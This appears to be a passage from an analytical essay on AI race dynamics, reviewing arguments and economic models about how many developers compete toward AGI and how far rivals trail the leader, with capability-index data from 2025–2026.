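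Christiano doubted that theft would be so easy. War requires a lot of equipment and personnel, so he thought AI looked better suited to production. If a company came to dominate the economy, he thought governments were more likely to confiscate its assets than it was to succeed in taking everyone else's. He saw one realistic way for a small group to gain most of the world's resources, which was for AI research to suddenly become far more valuable than almost anything else. A company's share of the world's resources might then rise from 0.01% to 90%. Investors would have to be caught by surprise, because otherwise they would invest heavily in the company's competitors.

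Christiano's figure also depends on the team's budget, and some budgets are now much larger. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the capital spending of Google's parent, Alphabet, at about $205 billion. A project of that size would need roughly a 75-fold gain to account for an eighth of today's world economy. Only part of Alphabet's spending goes to developing AI models, and its rivals have grown too. But a 75-fold gain is much less far-fetched than a 10,000-fold one, so the arrival of giant companies has made it easier for one project to dominate, even though it has also increased the number of projects.

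### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a slow takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that takeoff would be gradual and involve many projects. He supposed it would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that one project might still get far enough ahead to take over the world.

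He first claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, he thought that Germany in 1939 could have defeated the world of 1910. If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did before, and leads of that length are quite common.

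To build such a lead, a project would have to keep its best ideas secret while continuing to use everyone else's published ones. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government might pay for this for several years, as Google's parent company had paid for DeepMind's losses. He doubted that spies would become 10 times as effective just because AI research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that one project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

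Readers raised several objections. One thought that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the world of 1910 couldn't provide the supplies the country relied on. Another argued that a project that refused to sell its technology would have less money for computers and would fall behind those that sold theirs. A third pointed out that the figure of 30 years came from countries that already made up a large part of the world economy, whereas a project spending a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of it.

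Kokotajlo himself later found a fault that these readers had missed, and wrote that the argument "made a big mistake". He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals discover 30 new ideas a year, the rivals need three years to catch up. If AI makes everyone's research ten times as fast, the rivals discover 300 ideas a year and need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

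Whether the leader can accumulate that many depends on where its progress comes from. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, any two are like cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that even the leader would get most of its ideas, perhaps 90%, from public research. That research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and shrinks the gap in seconds. He concluded that the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the less likely decisive leads become, which was close to the opposite of what he first concluded.

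He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably get a decisive lead. For a slow takeoff, then, the number of projects that matter depends largely on how much of each project's progress reaches the others.

### What has spread between developers

Hanson's prediction that designs would converge came true. By the early 2020s nearly all leading language models were transformers, and programmers also used transformers for images, speech and protein structure. If an engineer at one company finds a better way to train a transformer, engineers at every other company can use it as soon as they hear about it. Yudkowsky's belief that projects would have incompatible designs was reasonable given the projects at the AGI conferences of 2008, but it was wrong about the systems that succeeded.

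LessWrong readers who revisited the debate in 2023 disagreed about how much else had spread. The reader who started the discussion thought Hanson had clearly won on both learned knowledge and improvements to programs. Developers often adapt networks that others have trained to new tasks. They can even merge two image generators descended from the same original by averaging the numbers inside them.

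Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had been right about learned knowledge. Averaging two networks works only if they share a starting point, which rival language models don't. Developers also train most new models from scratch and throw away what the old ones learned. No one has a practical way to move a fact directly from one company's language model into another's.

Hanson has the better case overall, because much of what a language model has learned can be passed to another model in plain English. In March 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $500, and trained a much smaller model on them. The smaller model followed instructions in a similar style. Models trained this way often pick up a stronger model's style more easily than its abilities, but a company that sells access to an AI can't entirely prevent others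 from using the AI's output to train their own models.

Secrecy has not kept methods inside one company for long either. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, again without explaining how to build one. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores on many tests. It published its method and the model's weights (the numbers a network learns in training), so anyone with suitable computers could run and modify the model. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

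Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and most of them had founded companies. One of them, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024, but FutureSearch now lists him among several prominent researchers who have left Google.

Partly as a result, leads have been short. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year from March 2023, and the longest lead since then was a little over three months (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

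A three-month lead would still be plenty if takeoff lasted two weeks. Papers, job changes and training on a rival's outputs all take weeks or months to have an effect, so they could make projects very similar before takeoff and still be too slow to help a follower during it. One of Grace's readers asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might need time to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might only work well on the leader's computers. A few weeks of hesitation would keep the rival from catching up if takeoff lasted days, but wouldn't matter if it lasted years.

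### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The length of takeoff is still the main uncertainty. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes one of the more detailed estimates. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. If each developer were three months behind the one in front, a dozen others could reach the 20% mark before the leader reached 100%.

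The most direct evidence would be a developer whose AI was making its research much faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own AI progress. AI was writing most of the lab's production code by then, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal measure of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

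AI can write most of the code without speeding up research very much, because people still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and work out what the results mean. If programming takes up 30% of a research project's time and AI does all of it instantly, the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast.

A few weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's stronger competitive position, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026). By this he meant AI that helps to build its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) gives examples such as designing networks, producing training data and finding bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process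 could run without people.

Kavukcuoglu's remarks may be consistent with the October report. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a developer may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these offered different combinations of speed and depth, so the releases don't show that capabilities were growing faster. The October report is the better evidence on speed because it relies on measurements, while neither account of the interview gives a figure for the effect.

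Even if AI has begun to speed up research, this hasn't yet given any developer a large lead. Google's gains brought Gemini 4 Argon level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Amodei wrote in September that AI progress had clearly accelerated since the summer, partly because AI was doing more AI research, and that this was happening across the industry. An acceleration shared by several companies is closer to what Hanson expected. By Kokotajlo's corrected argument, it would also shorten the leader's lead, measured in time, as long as the companies kept learning from each other.

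In 2008 Yudkowsky listed some things that should not happen if his analysis was right (p. 275). One was that programmers would push an AI that did little to modify itself up to human level, then to the level of a very smart person and then a bit further, without ever causing an intelligence explosion. Recent progress looks rather like the first part of that path. Developers have made language models steadily more capable, and several companies have kept pace with one another. This counts against Yudkowsky's picture but doesn't refute it, because he expected the fastest growth to start once an AI could do AI theory for itself, and at Google DeepMind people still direct most of the work.

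It may be hard to tell when that changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of AI ability may not reflect how much research AI is doing or what effect it has. It proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, which would probably rise if AI replaced researchers. Much of this information is available only to developers, who can also use a new model in their own research before releasing it. A company whose AI had started to speed up its work could therefore be further ahead than its public models suggest.

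## Models of who enters a race and how many teams are safe

The arguments from scarce ideas, neglect and fast takeoff are made in words rather than equations, so it is hard to tell exactly how many projects each one allows. Two mathematical models are more precise. Armstrong and colleagues modeled how the danger of a race changes with the number of teams in it. In 2019 the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modeled how many teams would choose to compete.

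### The number of teams as an input

Armstrong and colleagues modeled *n* teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team with capability 2 and safety level 0.5 scores 1.5, so it loses to a team with capability 1.8 and safety level 0.2, which scores 1.6.

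The model has two more parameters, enmity (*e*) and the importance of capability (*μ*). Enmity is how much a team minds losing. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point. If *μ* is 4, that is a quarter of the range of capability. If *μ* is 0.5, it is twice the range, so recklessness matters more than skill.

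The danger comes from the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. It is easiest to find when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. The derivation goes as follows:

1. All teams are in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.
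2. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
3. Winning is worth *s* on average, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
4. If the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. This happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*.
5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* is below *en*, and zero otherwise.

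The number of teams, *n*, matters at step 4. With more rivals, a team expects to lose less by cutting corners, because a team with a 1 in 30 chance of winning will probably never have to run its own unsafe AI. The gain from cutting corners in step 3 doesn't depend on *n*.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', strong teams are more careful than weak ones because they are more likely to win and so have more to lose from a dangerous AI. A team with capability *x* wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Balancing gain against cost as before gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/*k*, up to the maximum of 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. Averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, the risk is 1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *μ* is below *k*,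 and *k*<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>) otherwise.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth just below *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. The average risk is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *μ* is below *e*. When *μ* is larger, the risk has an extra term, (*μ* − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>).

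The formulas work for any number of teams, and these are the results for 2, 5 and 30 when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 4:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With 30 teams, what they know makes little difference. The average gap between the top two teams is 4/31, or about 0.13, so a leader who can see the gap takes only about 13% of the possible precautions.

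Nobody has measured *e* or *μ*, but the table shows that the result depends heavily on which teams you count. All 30 teams in the model draw their capabilities from the same range, so each has a real chance of winning. If only two of 30 teams were contenders, the result would be closer to the top row.

### When more teams make the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

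For example, if *μ* is 8 instead of 4 and *e* is still 1, the risk is 2.1% with two teams, falls to a low of 1.25% with four, and rises to 1.6% with five. With 30 teams it is 74%, because each extra team raises the capability a team needs before it feels able to take every precaution.

The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge. Splitting them up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

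A more serious weakness is the assumption that capabilities are spread uniformly. The lead shrinks as *n* grows because a uniform spread has a ceiling, and when many teams compete, several of them end up just below it. Suppose instead that capability has no ceiling and outstanding teams are rare, following an exponential distribution (each further step up in capability cuts the share of teams that reach it by the same proportion). The average gap between the best team and the runner-up is then the same with 30 teams as with two.

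The risk then does not depend on the number of teams. With *e* = 1 and an average capability of 0.5, it is 50% if no team knows any team's capability and about 57% if every team knows all of them. If outliers are more extreme still, adding teams widens the leader's average lead, and a leader who can see that lead becomes more careful.

Whether more teams make a race more dangerous therefore depends on whether the leading teams are close together. The AGI projects of 2020 were not, given how much they differed in size. But the leaders have since been only months apart, so a uniform distribution, in which the top teams are crowded together, probably describes them better.

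The model also leaves out luck, because the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to a version with two countries. The paper calls a race "decisive" if a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. In a less decisive race, cutting corners does less to improve a country's chance of winning, so countries usually take fewer risks.

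Luck also changes how information affects safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that letting rivals see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races, where luck matters little. In other races, rivals who learn they are far apart can relax, and this benefit outweighs the danger of rivals learning they are close.

The main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what an extra million dollars would achieve. Scientists in several countries were also still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the race became more decisive. Scaling has probably had a similar effect on AI. When developers can predict roughly how much better a model will become with ten times the computing power, money buys progress more reliably than it did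 when everyone was waiting for an insight.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered cases where the loser's work is dangerous too, for example because both sides run risky tests. Each side then has even less reason to be careful, since it bears the full burden of its precautions but controls only part of the risk. With maximum enmity, equal contributions to the danger, and no knowledge of anyone's capabilities, the safety level is half what it would be if only the winner's choices mattered. They did not extend this to more than two countries, but the problem would presumably be worse with 30.

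### The number of teams as an output

Naudé and Dimitri modeled a winner-takes-all race in which every team pays for its own research. A team that is unlikely to win may prefer not to enter, so the model lets each team choose how much to invest, and a team that invests nothing is not in the race.

Suppose a team invests *x*, and all the teams together invest *X*. The team's chance of winning is *ax*/(*b* + *X*). The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs the team *c* (in the earlier model, *c* stood for capability). The number *a* is the chance of winning that the team approaches as its own investment grows without limit. The number *b* reflects how hard AGI is, and it means that even a team with no rivals can fail.

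In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams want to win, and they invest as much as they can without expecting to lose money. A team that invests *x* breaks even when its expected winnings, *ax*/(*b* + *X*), equal its costs, *cx*. This happens when the total investment in the race, *X*, equals *a*/*c* − *b*, the team's competition coefficient. If the total is any higher, the team expects to lose money however little it invests.

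The team with the highest coefficient can therefore push all the others out. Suppose two teams both have an *a* of 0.5 and a *b* of 1, but Team A's research costs 0.1 per unit, a fifth less than Team B's 0.125. Their coefficients are 4 and 3. Team A keeps investing until the total reaches 4, and Team B stays out because it would lose money at any total above 3. Team A therefore invests all 4 units, wins with probability 0.4 and makes no profit on average.

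The result changes if Team A wants profit instead of victory. It then stops investing when another unit would cost more than it brings in, which happens when (*b* + *X*)² = (*a*/*c*)(*b* + Team B's investment). Team B still invests until the total reaches 3. With *X* = 3, the equation becomes 16 = 5(1 + Team B's investment), so Team B invests 2.2 and Team A invests 0.8. Both take part, and Team B is more likely to win even though it is less efficient. If both teams want profit, Team A invests about 1.2 and Team B about 0.8, so both still take part.

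Team B is kept out because the winner takes everything and because Team A is willing to spend the whole expected value of the prize to win. Naudé and Dimitri stressed that the teams' intentions matter. Those intentions greatly affect the number of entrants, because a leader that has to satisfy shareholders leaves room for teams that a leader set on winning would shut out.

### "No more than half a dozen or so"

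Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of competing teams would probably never be very large because AGI is so difficult to build. They put the number at "no more than half a dozen or so".

The model does not produce the figure of six entrants. If the teams' coefficients differ at all, it gives one entrant. If several teams have exactly the same coefficient, they can divide the investment among themselves in any way, so the model allows six entrants but also two or 60. Greater difficulty doesn't produce six entrants either. Raising *b* from 1 to 3 in the example lowers the coefficients from 4 and 3 to 2 and 1, and Team A still competes alone. Raising it to 6 makes both coefficients negative, so neither team competes.

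The estimate of half a dozen rests on AI patent data and on Naudé and Dimitri's judgement. Patents are a poor guide to AGI contenders. In 2019 IBM had the largest collection of AI patents, while OpenAI, which published GPT-2 that year, had hardly any. The estimate was still reasonable as a rough description of 2019, because few of the projects in surveys at the time had much chance of success. But an estimate for one year doesn't show how many teams there will ever be, and the model supports a claim about that only if the strongest team behaves like Team A.

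They also considered an intermediate prize for a team that achieves something valuable short of AGI. They argued that it would bring more teams into the race and make it more likely that someone succeeds. But whether it brings in more teams depends on how a team wins it.

Suppose the intermediate prize is worth half as much as the main one and the chance of winning it follows the same formula. Each unit of investment then brings in 1.5 times as much as before, and the coefficients rise from 4 and 3 to 6.5 and 5. Team A invests 6.5, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 40% to 43%, but Team B still stays out of the race.

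A consolation prize of 0.2 for any team that takes part without winning has a different effect, because Team B can cover some losses in the race with money it is fairly sure to get. Team A then invests about 4.1 and Team B about 2.7. A second prize can therefore support Naudé and Dimitri's conclusion only if a team can collect it without beating the strongest team to it.

### One entrant, two or fifteen

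Other standard models of winner-takes-all contests give different numbers. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder is certain to win. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) cites results by the economist Ron Siegel, who proved that only two players take part when there is one prize and the players' costs have a clear ranking. The weaker of the two earns nothing on average, so a third player with higher costs would expect to lose money.

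In a standard Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total investment, as with lottery tickets. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) notes that such a contest always has at least two active contestants. A lone player could win for certain with a tiny investment, so another could profit by joining. Team A can be the only entrant in Naudé and Dimitri's model because it wants victory more than profit.

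A Tullock contest can have many entrants if their costs are similar. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) works out who enters when every player seeks profit. With three players who value the prize equally, the one with the highest unit cost stays out if that cost is at least the sum of the other two. With more players, whether each one enters depends on how its cost compares with the costs of the more efficient players.

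Their condition makes it possible to see what a figure like half a dozen would require. Imagine a long line of possible teams that value the prize equally, each with costs a fixed percentage higher than the team before it:

| Cost increase from one team to the next | Teams that take part |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 100% | 2 |

An increase of about 7% gives exactly six teams. So a winner-take-all prize can attract anywhere from two teams to many, depending on how similar they are. Leading AI developers train similar designs, often on the same chips, so their costs per unit of research are more alike than those of the incompatible projects Yudkowsky had seen at AGI conferences. That favours more entrants.

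### Which assumptions failed

In Naudé and Dimitri's basic model, the team that finishes second earns nothing. In practice, a developer that trails the leader can still earn money by selling access to its models, so a race with a consolation prize is a fairly good description of what happened.

Investors have also funded teams that were not the favourites, which should not happen if everyone knows every team's coefficient, but in reality nobody does. Suppose Team B's investors believe that, with enough money, the chance of success could approach 65% instead of 50%. They then put Team B's coefficient at 4.2, just above Team A's, and think Team A should drop out. Any figure above 62.5% would have the same effect. A handful of investors with different opinions about what AGI needs could each fund a different team, believing it to be the strongest.

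No leader has tried to spend the full expected value of the prize. If AGI were worth $10 trillion, Team A would have to spend $4 trillion, about 20 times what Alphabet now invests in a year. No company can raise that much, and limited budgets let other teams enter. If each team can afford only 0.2 units of research, 15 teams invest a total of 3 units. Any team with a coefficient above 3 can then take part without expecting a loss, even if another has a coefficient of 4.

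Teams drop out when they can no longer keep up, and the weakest leave first when competing becomes more expensive. But this limits the number of entrants to six only under particular assumptions about costs, budgets and what losers earn.

### Newer models with many firms

Much of the newer work still has two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race for AGI, with the United States and China in mind. It lists the two-player setup as a limitation, since private companies and smaller countries may also be in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends an earlier two-company game to more companies. In each round, a company moves forward one step if it works safely and one and a half steps if it doesn't. The race ends at an unpredictable moment, and the leader collects a prize. As in the 2013 model, the number of companies is fixed before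 the game begins.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows any number of laboratories but uses three for its main calculations. Each divides its computing power between customers, safety work and research that makes its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. When the three race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. These two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. A common limit on capability research, chosen to suit all three laboratories, would lengthen takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

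Gan finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, as long as the extra laboratories don't themselves add to the danger at a given level of research. The reason is similar to step 4 of the 2013 derivation. Each of *N* laboratories counts only its own share of the damage its speed might cause, and this share shrinks as *N* grows. If every new laboratory brings its own danger, each laboratory may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

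In Gan's model, the problem would disappear if laboratories published everything immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Public information in the 2013 model is more limited, since teams know how capable their rivals are but can't copy them. A leader that sees its lead is small gets nervous, whereas copying would close the gap and remove the prize for being first. Gan adds that, in practice, laboratories publish late and keep some of their research private.

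Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, drop the winner-takes-all prize. Their two firms earn profits throughout, and a firm that stops developing still earns money from the technology it already has. A firm earns more when its own product improves and less when its rival's does. When the danger is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other stops too.

If the firms can see each other stop and know that both are rational, they stop by a definite point. Fudenberg and Koh note that this also holds for more than two firms, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it and follow. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh studied trust only for two firms, but the number of firms would matter. If each firm independently has a 95% chance of being the kind that stops when others do, the chance that all of them are that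 kind is 90% for two firms and 21% for 30.

The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) most directly contradicts the idea that only favourites compete. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and more goes into speed when the same total is spread over more firms. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

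Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had competed, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In Naudé and Dimitri's model, by contrast, a team that expects to lose money stays out and is no worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers could help in some circumstances, which agrees with the advice from 2013. They also find that giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner, which can raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the critical number the market is on.

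Few of these models calculate how many firms will enter. *Markets for Models* (2025) does so for firms that sell the predictions of their models. Each firm decides whether to enter without knowing what the others will do, and the rate of entry settles where the cost of entering equals a firm's expected profit. The actual number of entrants depends partly on chance. If six firms enter on average, between four and eight will enter about 70% of the time. There is no single winner, so the number depends on how much customers will pay and how quickly competition lowers prices.

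*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay entry to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself, which can leave too few firms in the market. If there are few early competitors, they may therefore be only the firms unwilling to wait, with others ready to follow once someone has shown what works.

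## How many well-funded developers there are now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public AI models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Many other organisations can afford to train a general-purpose model, so the number of well-funded developers in late 2026 is either about four or more than 40, depending on how close a developer's models must be to the strongest ones for it to count.

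### Developers that have trained a very large model

Epoch AI searched for public models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. By mid-2025 it had found 33, from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and none of the others made more than two.

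Epoch AI later gave a rough estimate above the threshold for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, so the count is at least 13 if that estimate is right. Moonshot, another Chinese company, has probably crossed the threshold too. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Artificial Analysis' November 2026 comparison of open-weight models, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as using 104 billion parameters at a time. Training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would have reached 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already trained a much smaller model on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025.

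Most of these figures are estimates, because the leading developers rarely publish the details. When Epoch AI has too little information about a model's training, it estimates the computing power used from the model's test scores. It checked this method on models whose computing power it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put one of Alibaba's older models above the threshold when the true figure was about a fifth below it. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that may be above the threshold.

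The threshold becomes a less useful measure of a developer each year. GPT-4, from 2023, used about twice that much computing power, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, used 50 times the threshold. An Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its top speed would need about seven million hours to do 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At $2 an hour, a company could reach the threshold for about $14 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments, and still be years behind the leading developers.

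A developer can also be near the front without crossing the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, with slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model scored almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch estimates took nearly seven times as many operations to train.

### Organisations that signed safety commitments

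In May 2024, 16 organisations promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, MiniMax, Mistral, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu and 01.AI.

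The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they are complying with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21:

- large technology companies: Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow
- developers known mainly for language models: Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI, Pleias and Writer
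- makers of image generators: Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
- other, mostly European, firms: AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora and Open Hippo

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission says this chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, so most of the signatories have little to do under it.

Neither list is a good guide to who could build AGI. Signing requires little of a company, and some may sign because they sell software in Europe. The EU list omits Meta and every Chinese developer. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear on neither list, though both are much closer to the frontier of AI capability than most signatories.

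### Start-ups with a billion dollars

At least nine AI laboratories founded since 2020 had each raised $1 billion or more by early 2026, according to funding announcements. They are Anthropic and MiniMax (founded in 2021), Inflection (2022), Mistral, Moonshot and xAI (2023), Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI (2024), and Thinking Machines Lab (2025). MiniMax's total includes money from its stock-market listing in January 2026.

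This count leaves out OpenAI, Cohere and Zhipu, which are older, and DeepSeek, which started with money from its founder's hedge fund. It also leaves out robot makers such as Figure, which have raised as much but have a narrower aim.

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but it stopped competing to build the best general-purpose models after Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Excluding it leaves eight developers. That count includes xAI, which is now part of SpaceX but still trains its own models.

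The results so far are uneven. In its November comparison, Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's best open-weight model 46 points, compared with 31 for Thinking Machines', 26 for Mistral's and 18 for Reflection's. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a model, so nobody outside the company could judge its progress.

### How far the followers are behind

Test scores give a better idea of who is competitive. If a developer's best model in December is only as good as the world's best model was in June, the developer is six months behind.

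Epoch AI's capabilities index is useful for this because it puts results from many different tests on one scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These were the best scores by mid-June 2026, with each lag measured from the date when somebody first released a better model:

| Developer | Best model | Score | Approximate lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
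| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Under 2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10–12 |

In June, three developers were clearly within six months of the leader and Meta was on the borderline, so the count was three or four. Meta scored less than 0.2 points below the record from six months earlier, which was 154.7. In another version of the index, Epoch AI scored the same Meta model almost a point above that record. The margin of error on Meta's score is more than ten points wide, so these differences are too small to show whether Meta was within six months of the leader.

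Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on its own index in mid-July, up from two in early June. Anthropic had 60 points, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceX's xAI 54, and Z.ai and Meta 51 each. Google wasn't among the six, but by October its best model was level with OpenAI's.

In early December 2026, at least four developers were within six months of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Six months earlier, just before Claude Fable 5 came out, the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot had all passed that score by July, and Google had done so by October. xAI was two points short in July and may have passed it since.

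The twelve-month count includes developers whose models beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which held Epoch AI's record in early December 2025. No Google model had reached 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-July, so every developer that had reached 51 was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. This adds xAI, Z.ai and Meta. In November, Artificial Analysis scored models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Tencent slightly above Z.ai's newest open-weight model, which adds those two companies.

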